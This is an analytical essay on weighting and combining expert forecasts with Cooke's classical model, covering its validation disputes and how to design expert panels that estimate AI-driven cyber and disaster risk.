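Suppose the severely overconfident forecaster in the last row has an information score of 2 and the well-calibrated one in the first row has a score of 1. With five test questions, the well-calibrated forecaster scores higher, 0.50 to 0.46, but with only two, the overconfident one does, 0.66 to 0.56. Colson and Cooke argue that a small test set doesn't bias the ratio because it weakens the test equally for both methods. That would be true if both were equally well calibrated, but the weighted forecasts seem to be more overconfident.

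A panel on health insurance grants in Nebraska shows the effect in real data. It was the only one of the 33 panels in which performance weighting lost in-sample, with a combined score of 0.05 against 0.26. The weighted forecast's statistical accuracy on all ten questions was just 0.03. In cross-validation, performance weighting lost whenever the test held back 40% or more of the questions, but it won by a factor of 1.73 when the test held back 20%, so Nebraska counts as one of the 26 wins.

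Larger test sets leave fewer questions for setting the weights, so they bias the comparison the other way, against performance weighting. With half the questions held back, performance weighting did better in 22 of 33 panels, and the typical ratio was 1.28. The true advantage for panels like these is probably modest, but it doesn't depend entirely on the choice of test.

### When weighting fails

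In-sample scores don't reliably predict which panels will benefit from performance weighting. The "San Diego" panel on surgical procedures had an in-sample combined score of 0.61 with performance weights and 0.36 with equal weights. In cross-validation, performance weighting scored lower than equal weighting at every training-set size, and less than half as high in the 80% test. Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst who finds this pattern could use equal weights for that panel.

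A better sign is whether the panel has at least one very well-calibrated member, because weighting helps little if no one forecasts well, even on a large panel. In the 49 panels, the typical ratio was 2.1 where the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, and 1.2 where it was lower. The number of experts and calibration questions mattered less.

Even a successful test doesn't validate the particular weights a client receives. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues trained the weights on every possible set of 13 questions, which gave 560 versions. Eight experts received weight in at least one version, and seven of them had weights that ranged from 0 to 100% across versions. The test therefore compared equal weighting with the average performance of hundreds of quite different forecasts. It supports the method in general, but the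 client gets only one of those forecasts and can't tell whether it is good.

Cooke, Wittmann and colleagues (2014), in *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, tried a more extreme test. They set the weights for their panel on invasive fish using only one or two of the 15 calibration questions, then scored the result on all 15. Performance weighting still beat equal weighting overall, although results varied widely. This doesn't justify using so few questions, because nearly all the carp experts were well calibrated, and almost any small group of them would have given an accurate forecast that was narrower than the full panel's. Cooke and colleagues themselves warn against relying on so few questions and say that nobody yet knows the best way to run these tests.

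### The dispute over leaving out one question

Clemen raised the question of out-of-sample performance in 2008, and his own test was less favourable to Cooke. He removed one calibration question, set the weights from the rest, predicted the missing answer, and repeated this for every question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be due to chance. Cooke checked half of these results and found them correct, but he disputed the test.

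His objection is easiest to see with a coin. One expert says that the chance of heads is 80%, another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts did equally well, so each gets half the weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. Now remove one tail. The other nine tosses make the first expert four times as credible as the second, and the combined forecast becomes

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for heads, and 0.32 for tails

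The missing toss was a tail, so the forecast does worse than a forecast of 50%. Removing a head causes the same problem in reverse. Similarly, each time a question is removed, the expert who was most wrong about it gains weight just before the weights are tested on that question.

This bias affects other tests as well as Clemen's. If the analyst removes two tosses at a time, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the actual result rises only from 32% to 36%, still well below 50%. Colson and Cooke's test may therefore underrate performance weighting too, which would partly offset its leniency toward overconfidence.

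Cooke also points out that removing one question can change the weights a great deal. In a panel on the spread of radioactive material, one expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100% depending on which of the 23 questions Cooke removed. He presents this as a problem with Clemen's test, but it is also a problem for the client, whose answer could have been noticeably different if the analyst had left out one question.

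In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) also left out one question at a time. Across 40 panels, they found no significant difference between performance and equal weighting, although their earlier study of 28 panels had favoured performance weighting. Cooke objects that many of their scores don't match the published ones, and he couldn't identify six of the 28 panels. But his detailed list of discrepancies concerns the earlier study, so it undermines that study's support for performance weighting at least as much as the later finding of no significant difference.

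Checking the calculations hasn't always favored performance weighting. Another team had reported that it narrowly won on a panel about Vesuvius, with a combined score of 0.377 against 0.365 for equal weighting. Cooke's supplement says that this team's program chose the cut-off incorrectly. With the corrected program, equal weighting wins clearly, by 0.380 to 0.231.

Cooke's first test used 13 panels with at least 16 calibration questions each. He split each panel's questions in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons, and Cooke put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012. But the two comparisons from each panel involve the same experts, so they aren't independent. Performance weighting won both comparisons in nine panels, lost both in two, and split the other two. Leaving out the split panels, nine or more wins out of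 11 would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

The largest test, by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, used every possible way of dividing the questions in 62 panels.

| Test | Questions held back | Wins for performance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 panels |
| Lin and Cheng | One at a time | No significant difference in 40 panels |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons, from 13 panels |
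| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split | 45 of 62 panels |
| Colson and Cooke | 20% | 26 of 33 panels |
| Cooke and colleagues | 20% | 42 of 49 panels |

These tests share much of their data, so adding up their wins would count some panels more than once. Colson and Cooke removed the overlap between Eggstaff's panels and their own, along with studies that Eggstaff had divided into parts. Performance weighting won on 54 of the remaining 73 panels when Colson and Cooke averaged the results over every size of training set. This is the strongest result for performance weighting because it includes no panel twice and doesn't rely on two-question tests. Cooke helped write most of the favourable studies, but the data are public and anyone can repeat the calculations.

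All of the larger favourable tests used optimised global weights, so they don't show how well item weights would do on new questions. They also didn't test weights with no cut-off, which did best in Calleo's simulations.

### Whether the differences between experts are noise

Some critics doubt that the scores measure anything lasting. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argued that unequal weights were unlikely to help much, because expertise is hard to measure reliably and validly. An expert might score badly because they were tired, distracted or given an unlucky set of questions. The extreme version of this view, which Cooke and colleagues call the Random Expert Hypothesis, is that all the differences in experts' scores are noise.

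They tested it by randomly reassigning the answers to each calibration question among a panel's members, so that each "scrambled expert" had a mixture of different people's answers. They scored the scrambled experts in the usual way and repeated the process 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels. If the differences between experts are noise, the real panel's scores should be similar to those of a typical scrambled panel.

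Suppose one expert's 90% ranges miss none of ten answers and another's miss eight. Their statistical accuracy scores are 0.55 and 0.000005, which average about 0.28. If scrambling gives each expert four misses, both score 0.10. So if some experts are consistently better than others, the real panel will tend to have a higher average score, a higher highest score and a lower lowest score than the scrambled panels.

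If the hypothesis were true, about 2.5 of the 49 panels would have an average statistical accuracy above the 95th percentile of their scrambled versions. Cooke and colleagues found 20, which would happen by chance about once in 15 trillion. The average was above the scrambled median in 42 panels. The published p-values imply that the worst expert was worse than the scrambled median in 40 panels and the best was better in 37, so the evidence for persistently bad experts is somewhat stronger than the evidence for persistently good ones.

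The differences could still be noise in many individual panels. Cooke and colleagues estimate that they are noise in about one in five, because the 49 panels' p-values add up to 10.64. But the average p-value is 0.5 for panels whose differences are noise, so a total of 10.64 could include as many as 21 such panels, or 43%.

They also argue that anyone who considers equal weighting at least as good as performance weighting must accept the Random Expert Hypothesis, but this doesn't follow. Even when experts differ in lasting ways, equal weighting can do just as well because their errors cancel out or because ten questions are too few to estimate the weights properly. The scrambling test shows that there are lasting differences between experts, but only an out-of-sample test can show whether performance weights capture enough of them to beat equal weighting.

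Related questions could also explain the result. An expert with one mistaken belief may get a set of related questions wrong, and scrambling would spread those errors among the other experts. The real panel would then differ from the scrambled ones even if the mistaken belief was irrelevant to the questions of interest.

### Better best guesses

Cooke's scores don't measure how close an expert's median is to the truth, but weighting may improve the median too. In a panel for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the medians of both the equally weighted and the performance-weighted pools were close to 200.

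Across 570 predictions, the average of the experts' medians typically had 1.65 times the error of the performance-weighted pool's median and 1.46 times the error of the equally weighted pool's median. Cooke and colleagues describe these as 65% and 46% reductions in error, but the ratios correspond to reductions of 39% and 32%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from averaging whole distributions, which requires no calibration questions. Performance weights cut the remaining error by only about 12%, and this comparison uses the same questions that set the weights.

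Performance weighting also has some out-of-sample support. Colson and Cooke report that in Eggstaff's tests, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. This is weaker evidence than the number of predictions suggests, because they all reuse the answers of the same few hundred experts.

### Applying the results to AI risk

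These tests didn't include a market, so they can't show whether a weighted panel would beat one. In an older panel that comes close to such a comparison, financial experts saw the Amsterdam stock exchange's closing prices and predicted its opening level the next day. They were very well calibrated, but Cooke and Goossens report that they couldn't predict the opening better than a simple historical average. The closing prices apparently already reflected what the experts knew. This is a reason to doubt that panels can beat strong markets like a busy stock exchange, but it leaves open whether they can beat weak ones, such as a thinly traded contract on an AI disaster.

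Nearly all the tested answers were also quantities that someone could measure during the study or soon afterwards. Researchers can use them to check whether experts' 90% ranges are about right for such quantities. A question about an unprecedented AI disaster depends on outcomes far outside those ranges, and a panel would need hundreds of calibration questions to check experts' 1% probabilities in the same way.

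Experts who do well on one kind of question don't necessarily do well on another. Cooke and Goossens cite research showing that experts' scores on general-knowledge questions don't predict their scores in their own field. Even calibration questions from the experts' field can be poor tests. A panel on space debris forecast conditions in orbit for the next ten years, and its calibration questions were about how much tracked debris had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts assumed steady growth, but the true numbers fluctuated from year to year. Cooke and Goossens concluded that the experts had no relevant knowledge for those questions. A panel forecasting AI in 2035 could have the same problem if its calibration questions were about this year's incidents or benchmark scores.

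## Setting up a panel on an AI risk question

Suppose a government office convenes a panel in January 2027 to estimate the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2035. Much of the quality of the panel's answer depends on choices the organiser makes before anyone gives an estimate, starting with the wording of the question.

### Turning the event into a quantity

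The office wants the probability of a single event, which is hard to score with Cooke's method. In his version for events, experts sort events into bins, such as "10% to 20% likely", and the analyst checks how often the events in each bin happen. When experts give ranges for quantities instead, every calibration question tests the same four stated probabilities, so all the answers can count toward one test, even if there are only ten. Answers about events are spread across many bins. If an expert gives 10% to events that happen 20% of the time, the analyst needs 70 to 80 events with that forecast for an 80% chance of detecting the error, and every other bin needs its own set of events. Hanea and Nane add that the standard software doesn't support this version, and that a panel shouldn't mix the two types of question.

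Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, recommend recasting a probability as a frequency where that makes sense, and asking experts for percentiles. The organiser can do something similar with a loss: "What will be the largest damage, in US dollars, from any single AI-driven event between January 2027 and December 2035?" Suppose an expert gives a 5th percentile of $0.5 billion, a median of $20 billion and a 95th percentile of $500 billion. The chance of at least $100 billion is then 5% plus part of the 45% that lies between the median and the 95th percentile. If the analyst spreads that 45% evenly on a logarithmic scale,

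chance = 0.05 + 0.45 × ln(500/100) / ln(500/20) = 27.5%

On an ordinary dollar scale, the same three numbers give 42.5%. Analysts usually choose the scale based on how far apart the whole panel's answers are, so one colleague's extreme answer could cause a 15-point change in the percentage this expert's answer implies. Asking for the 75th percentile as well, which the software allows, would make the result depend less on the scale.

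The organiser can also ask about a rate. Disasters of this size are too rare for anyone to check a forecast of how many happen per year, so it helps to ask about smaller incidents and then about the share of them that become disasters. If incidents happen independently,

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − e^(−N × s)

where *N* is the expected number of AI-driven incidents that do at least $100 million in damage by 2035, and *s* is the share of those that reach $100 billion. With 40 incidents and a share of 1%, the chance is 33%. With a share of 2%, it is 55%. The organiser can start checking forecasts of the smaller incidents within a year, but not the share, which matters just as much.

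*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks more finely. Experts estimate the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. Smaller pieces are easier to estimate and to match with evidence. But experts may picture different attacks when they estimate the same step, and any list of steps leaves out routes that nobody thought of.

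The panel should still estimate the probability directly, as a check. If an expert's direct answer is 5% but their answer to the loss question implies 28%, the facilitator can ask them to explain the difference. Hanea, Hemming and Nane suggest also asking for the lowest and highest plausible probabilities, because this may improve the best guess, though few studies have tested this. For a one-off event, they would use only the best guess in later calculations, since the bounds have no clear meaning.

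Before the panel meets, one or two specialists who won't be on it should try out all the questions. They can check whether "AI-driven" is clear enough to settle borderline cases.

### Choosing the experts

Hanea, Hemming and Nane review simulations and experiments that suggest 5 to 12 experts are enough. With fewer than 5, one unusual answer can move the average a lot, and beyond 12, each new person adds little. Practical guides suggest 4 to 10, plus a few spares in case people drop out.

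The 2035 question spans more fields than any one specialist knows. AI researchers can judge what future models will be able to do, but the damage also depends on how hospitals, banks and power grids fail, so the panel needs people who work on those too. A forecaster with a good record is also useful. Murray and colleagues asked experienced forecasters to question the specialists' reasoning during the discussion.

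Finding experts through other experts is convenient but risky. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe an OECD project that asked computer scientists to rate what AI can do. Of about 170 candidates for one large survey, 119 were recommended by experts who already worked with the project. Relying on recommendations may do little harm in a survey about current systems' abilities, but on AI risk, people often recommend colleagues who share their view of the danger. An organiser should therefore recruit through several unconnected networks and record who declines.

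### Writing calibration questions about AI

The best calibration questions are about the near future, because experts can't look up the answers, but such questions can be hard to write. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues struggled to write ones about the Great Barrier Reef that would resolve within three to six months, even though scientists monitor the reef closely, as they report in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. It is easier to write them about AI, because companies and research groups publish new figures all the time. The questions below would suit a panel that meets in January 2027. They use estimates from the research group Epoch AI and entries in the AI Incident Database, a public list of reported harms.

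| Subject | Calibration question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | What is the highest percentage of tasks that any publicly released model will have solved on the chosen cybersecurity benchmark's official leaderboard on 31 March 2027? | Success in a test isn't harm |
| Incident count | How many incidents dated January to March 2027 will the AI Incident Database list on 30 April 2027? | The count depends on press coverage |
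| Compute | How many arithmetic operations will Epoch AI estimate for the largest training run of any model released from January to March 2027, as listed on 30 April? | The "true" answer is itself an estimate |
| Revenue | How much data-centre revenue, in US dollars, will the chipmaker Nvidia report for the quarter ending in January 2027? | Experts can copy financial analysts' forecasts |

A panel needs at least 15 such questions, in the same format as the questions of interest, and they shouldn't all depend on the pace of AI progress.

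Counts that are usually zero make bad calibration questions. If the organiser asked how many AI incidents will kill at least 50 people next quarter, most experts would give zero as both their low value and their best guess, and the scores would depend on how the analyst treats zeros. Two of Hemming and colleagues' 13 questions had this problem. When they changed the recorded answers from zero to 0.000011, the typical statistical accuracy of the equally weighted forecasts rose from 0.36 to more than 0.5.

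A more serious problem is that experts who forecast benchmarks and revenue well may not forecast harm well. Murray and colleagues point out that tests of a model's abilities often miss how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how an attack leads to damage. Someone could predict benchmark scores accurately without knowing how a power grid fails. Hanea, Hemming and Nane say that researchers don't yet know how well experts extend their knowledge to neighbouring fields. Some evidence suggests that skill may not carry over even between tasks within a field. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the connections between quantities.

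An organiser can make about half the calibration questions about harm, such as reported fraud losses, ransomware payments or the length of power cuts. The analyst should score the two halves separately. If different experts do well on each half, weights based on all the questions together may favour the wrong people. Experts who score well on the harm questions may still be poorly prepared to judge an unprecedented loss, because those questions cover only ordinary ones.

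### Keeping the answers up to date

A panel's answers can go out of date within months. A new model may do things the experts assumed were years away, or its developer may add safeguards that make an old worry irrelevant. Murray and colleagues note that the most thorough evidence goes out of date fastest. Tests in which specialists try to make a model misbehave, and studies of how much the model helps people do harmful tasks, apply only to the model tested. Benchmarks last longer, but they stop distinguishing between models once the best ones get nearly everything right.

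Their solution is to make the questions conditional on what a model can do. For example, experts might estimate the chance that a criminal group could develop a certain type of malware if the hardest benchmark task its AI model could solve was task X. The experts then repeat the estimate for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. When a new model comes out, the analyst can look up the hardest task it solves and use the matching estimate, without calling the panel back.

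This stops working once models can solve every task on the list, and a change in defences can make the estimates wrong even sooner. A single risk model can also take each expert up to a month of part-time work. The organiser should at least date the result and say in advance which events would require a new round.

### Deciding whether the experts should confer

In Cooke's original method, experts don't discuss their answers. The IDEA protocol has them talk between two private estimates, and its name comes from its four steps:

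1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and the background material, then privately gives an estimate with reasons.
2. Discuss: the facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names, and the experts compare evidence and clear up misunderstandings. They don't have to agree.
3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. Aggregate: the analyst combines the second estimates with a formula.

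For a quantity, each estimate has four parts:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

Experts give their best guess after the two limits so that they don't settle on one number first and build a narrow range around it. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that experts are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when they must give fixed percentiles.

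The analyst then converts everyone's ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert expects 90 incidents, with a range of 60 to 150 and 60% confidence. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60:

low = 90 − 30 × 1.5 = 45

high = 90 + 60 × 1.5 = 180

The analyst can treat 45, 90 and 180 as the 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile, and score them with Cooke's method. The conversion is crude and can produce impossible values. If the expert's lowest value had been 20, it would have been converted to minus 15 incidents. For the probability of a single event, IDEA omits the fourth question, which asks how confident the expert is in the range.

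Delphi and SHELF, the Sheffield framework, also start with private judgments but differ in what happens next.

| Method | Contact between experts | What produces the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cooke's method | No discussion of their answers | A formula that weights experts by their scores |
| Delphi | Anonymous summaries between rounds, no direct discussion | Usually a formula applied to the last round, sometimes repeated rounds until the group converges |
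| IDEA | Direct discussion between two private estimates | A formula applied to the second estimates |
| SHELF | Direct discussion with a facilitator after private estimates | The group, which agrees on one distribution |

The experts on a SHELF panel don't have to agree completely. They can consider how a rational, impartial observer would summarise the group's views, according to *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024). Soares and colleagues think SHELF may suit subjects with little evidence, where experts need to learn from each other, but warn that seeking consensus can make the final range too narrow. This is a serious drawback for AI risk, because decision-makers need to know how much the experts disagree.

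There is very little evidence on how accurate SHELF is. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compared it with equal weighting and Cooke's method on one clinical trial. Hanea, Hemming and Nane report that the agreed distribution was better than all three experts' initial estimates, and believe this was the first test of SHELF's performance.

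The evidence for IDEA comes from the same IARPA tournament as the Good Judgment Project's. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues studied 150 participants over four years in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. The participants ranged from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts and worked in groups of about ten. Together they answered 155 questions on geopolitics, economics and military events, though nobody answered more than 96. Most participants had better Brier scores after discussion than before.

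The study had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. Participants who posted more comments and sources also had better scores, but keen forecasters may both post more and forecast better. Ranges also became narrower after discussion, but Hanea and colleagues found no reliable relationship between narrow ranges and accuracy among the 53 participants who answered at least 20 questions.

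IDEA is still the best default for the 2035 question. Experts can sort out what "AI-driven" means, which they can't easily do in a Delphi, and they remain free to disagree at the end. The organiser needs to make sure that experts give their second estimates. In the OECD project, experts often said in meetings how they would change their ratings, but none went back to the survey when invited to. *Eliciting group judgements about replicability* (Pearson, Fraser and colleagues) describes a website for the repliCATS panels that makes the second estimate a separate stage and gives each participant an avatar in place of a name. An AI panel could use a similar site and collect the second estimates before the meeting ends.

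### Combining the answers

Averaging experts' whole distributions is a better choice than averaging their lowest values, best guesses and highest values separately, as many IDEA panels do. Hemming and colleagues compared the two methods with 58 reef experts in eight groups, using the 13 questions mentioned earlier. Averaging the values separately gave a typical statistical accuracy of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for averaging whole distributions with equal weights.

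Cooke's weights improved these forecasts only modestly. Typical statistical accuracy was no higher than with equal weights, but the information score rose from 1.14 to between 1.56 and 1.68 under three of the four weighting schemes. The gain may be smaller on new questions, because the researchers used the same 13 questions to set the weights and to test them. With optimised weights, some groups' best guesses were also less accurate than a middling individual's.

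Hanea and colleagues tried Cooke's weights on single-event probabilities. The tournament's many questions made this possible, but only one of its four years provided enough data. The weights slightly improved the Brier score of a "super-group" of people with the best records from the year before. With equal weights, this group had already done better than the others. Both differences could be due to chance. For a panel on AI, choosing good forecasters at the start may achieve much of what weighting would.

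If the panel has divided the risk into pieces, the analyst should calculate each expert's overall estimate before combining the estimates. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks a year with a 1% chance of success each, and another expects two attacks with a 50% chance each. Both expect one successful attack a year, but averaging the pieces first gives 51 attacks with a 25.5% chance of success each, or about 13 successful attacks a year. Murray and colleagues avoid this by drawing all the values in each simulation run from a single expert.

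The organiser should choose the formula for combining the experts' estimates before seeing any answers, because reasonable formulas can give quite different results. If the experts fall into two camps, one near 2% and the other near 60%, the report should give both figures as well as the average.

### Secrecy, conflicts of interest and publication

A panel can include laboratory staff or officials with security clearance, and everyone on it can sign the same confidentiality agreement. A company might then let the panel see unpublished test results. The analyst could also draw calibration questions from these results, much as Hanea and Nane suggest doing with confidential reports on salmonella outbreaks. But the people who ran the tests would already know the answers, so the analyst couldn't score them on those questions.

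Secrecy also makes discussion less useful. If only the laboratory employee has seen the evidence, they may be able to say that an estimate is too low but not explain why. The other panelists must then trust the claim or ignore it. Hanea and colleagues say it is unknown whether their results would hold in groups whose members guard information or compete for status. A panel of people from rival AI companies could have both problems.

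Many of the best-informed people also have a stake in the answer. An AI lab employee may own shares that would lose value under strict regulation, while a safety researcher's funding may depend on people taking the risk seriously. Soares and colleagues warn that wishful thinking and attention to convenient evidence can distort estimates even without a formal conflict of interest. They add that performance weighting may give the most influence to experts who are well informed but biased. A high score on questions about chip revenue is not evidence that an expert will be impartial about their employer.

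Experts can declare their interests on the consent form, and the analyst can calculate the result with and without those who have a stake. Suppose three laboratory employees estimate the risk at 10% and five outsiders estimate it at 40%. The average is about 29% with the employees and 40% without them. The analyst can't tell from these numbers whether the employees are biased or know about safeguards that the outsiders haven't seen.

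The organiser can ask for estimates before and after the panel sees confidential material, to show how much the result depends on it. If the average falls from 35% to 15%, readers know that most of the change rests on evidence they can't check. An independent reviewer with access to the material could then report whether it supports the change.

The rest should be public as far as possible. Hanea and Nane recommend publishing all the questions. A useful report would also include the formula, the experts' scores, their reasons, and both rounds of estimates under code numbers. It should list names or employers separately from the estimates, because readers could otherwise work out which of the eight panelists gave which answer.

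### How panels go wrong

Some common failures leave signs in the answers or the recruitment records.

| Problem | How it shows | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates cluster around a number in the briefing, or barely move when important new evidence comes up | Leave existing forecasts out of the briefing and ask for the limits before the best guess |
| Too many worried or unworried experts | The result changes sharply when the analyst leaves out everyone recruited through one network | Recruit through several networks and ask those who decline for a quick estimate |
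| Vague terms | Experts give similar reasons but very different numbers | Test the wording on borderline cases, then rewrite it and ask again |
| Fatigue | Later answers have rounder numbers, repeated ranges and shorter reasons, or people drop out | Ask fewer questions, vary their order between experts and spread them over several days |

Anchoring is easy to confuse with good judgment. Hanea, Hemming and Nane report that IDEA participants tend to keep their first estimates unless they hear good reasons to change, which is sensible if those estimates were careful. Murray and colleagues tested for anchoring more directly by secretly replacing three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, with false ones before asking a cybersecurity expert to review all twelve. The expert objected to all three false ones. The test involved only one reviewer, but any organiser could repeat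 it with little effort.

Selection bias is harder to detect from the answers alone, because experts from one school of thought will agree closely, just as they would if the evidence were strong. The organiser can learn more by comparing the experts who joined the panel with those who declined.

Fatigue limits how many questions a panel can answer. Hanea, Hemming and Nane cite advice that 20 questions a day is reasonable, so 15 calibration questions leave room for only five others. Dividing a risk into pieces greatly increases the load. With 20 pieces, five levels of AI ability, four numbers per estimate and two rounds, each expert would have to give 800 numbers. Murray and colleagues let experts answer in their own time over a longer period, and didn't ask how AI would change steps that already had more than an 85% chance of success without it.

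## How AI risk assessments use expert panels today

Expert panels supply many of the published numbers on AI risk. The table lists five recent examples. All five follow set rules for questioning the panel, but none weights experts by their performance on calibration questions, the main idea of Cooke's method.

| Assessment | Who answers | Procedure | Combining rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware pilot (2025) | 7 cybersecurity experts | IDEA, in a two-hour workshop | Mean |
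| Ransomware model (2025) | 9 cybersecurity experts | IDEA, mostly in the experts' own time | Simulation that draws on each expert equally often |
| Delphi study of 24 risks (2025) | 272 AI experts | Delphi, three rounds | Mean |
| LEAP (monthly since 2025) | 339 AI experts, plus superforecasters and the public | Repeated survey | Median of each group |
| AI forecasting dashboard (weekly since September 2026) | 4 AI models | Each model does its own research | Median |

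Weighting experts equally would matter less if most of them were well calibrated. On the newer panels that used Cooke's method, only about a quarter of experts had a statistical accuracy of at least 0.05. Without calibration questions, nobody can tell which members of the AI panels would reach that level.

### One step of a cyberattack

AI companies often measure what a model can do, such as how many hacking exercises it solves, but someone still has to judge how much a model with that score would help a real criminal. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used a panel to make this judgment in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They described a criminal group that had already got past a large company's staff with targeted phishing emails, and asked the panel how likely the group was to develop and deploy malware successfully. Professional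 forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%.

The panel estimated this chance for five levels of AI ability. Each level corresponded to a task from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and the experts assumed it was the hardest task the group's AI model could solve. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours on the five tasks. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read about it and give an estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise.

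The experts worked in two groups with the same materials. These are the averages of their revised estimates for the three easiest tasks.

| Fastest human time on the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a capable AI model would help them a lot. For a model that could solve the next task, which took the fastest team about four hours, the group's average rose to 58%. Group B thought that the exercises were too tidy to be good evidence about real malware, which involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of an AI model.

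Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group but not between the two groups. One member of Group B lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30%. An organiser who had run only one group would have seen the experts largely agree, with no sign that a similar group would reach a quite different answer. A panel on AI risk should therefore split into at least two discussion groups if it has enough members.

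Across both groups, Murray and colleagues concluded that the AI models of the time raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Only five of the nine participants' estimates count for the harder tasks, because two people left halfway through and two others misunderstood the question. The tasks also came in order of difficulty, so some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate each time, which a random order would have avoided.

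### From one step to a yearly loss

Murray and colleagues have since turned this approach into a six-step method for whole attacks:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage.
3. Estimate all of these for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
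4. Match each factor to a benchmark that says something about it.
5. Ask experts how the factor changes as AI models solve harder tasks on that benchmark.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation that gives a range for the yearly loss.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine attack scenarios, from an amateur redirecting a company's invoices to a state stealing secrets. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Because each scenario takes experts weeks or months, these experts worked on only one, ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. For the other eight scenarios, they used an AI model in place of experts.

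The ransomware model starts from a world without useful AI. It has 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success:

yearly loss = 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million

Even these starting values are uncertain. The modellers used an average ransom payment of about $550,000, though some of their sources put it as high as $3.9 million. They assumed that 30% of victims pay, which gives an average of $165,000 per successful attack, and added $650,000 for recovery costs.

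To see how a benchmark score changes the result, take the number of criminal groups. The modellers link it to BountyBench, which tests AI models on 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. These tasks resemble the early steps of a ransomware attack, so a model that does well on them might bring in groups that couldn't have attempted one before. In October 2025, the modellers used 12.5% as the best score on the benchmark. The AI-simulated experts thought that about 12 groups would be active if criminals had a model that good, and about 18 if they had one that could do every task. With everything else unchanged, the yearly loss would rise as follows:

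| AI ability | Criminal groups | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| No useful help | 10 | $102 million |
| Solves 12.5% of BountyBench | 12 | $123 million |
| Solves all of BountyBench | 18 | $184 million |

A change in any other factor also changes the total proportionally. If AI raised the chance of success at one step from 25% to 65%, the top of the pilot's range, the yearly loss would be 2.6 times as high.

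The full model varies all the factors together and uses each expert's entire range. In the version with simulated experts, the most likely yearly loss for AI with October 2025 abilities was $103 million, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. For AI that could solve every benchmark task, the most likely loss was $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion.

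The $103 million and the original $102 million were calculated differently, so their closeness doesn't show that the AI of 2025 made no difference. The $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses, while the $103 million is the most common result of a simulation, and the two methods can give very different results. For example, multiplying the simulation's most likely chance of success at each step gives 11% for the whole attack, or 4% if the victim must also pay. The most likely value in the simulation was 1.6%. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

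The modellers had no outcomes to check the nine human experts' estimates against, so they looked at whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. This is a poor substitute for calibration questions, because an expert who confidently and correctly disagreed with the group would get a low score. Simpler checks for mistakes may be more useful. One expert gave a value a third as high as the baseline estimate without AI, apparently having overlooked that baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

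### Whether to ask for the total instead

One critic of the nine models thinks it would be better to ask experts for the yearly loss directly than to multiply the factors, because the factors affect each other. If ransomware becomes very profitable, more groups will take it up. As losses grow, companies will spend more on defence, and the easiest targets will run out. An expert who estimates the total can allow for these effects, which are left out of a model that treats the factors as independent.

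The critic also distrusts the agreement that narrow questions produce. Experts who agree about every factor but disagree about the total must disagree about how to combine the factors. The organiser chooses the model that combines them, so the published range does not reflect this disagreement.

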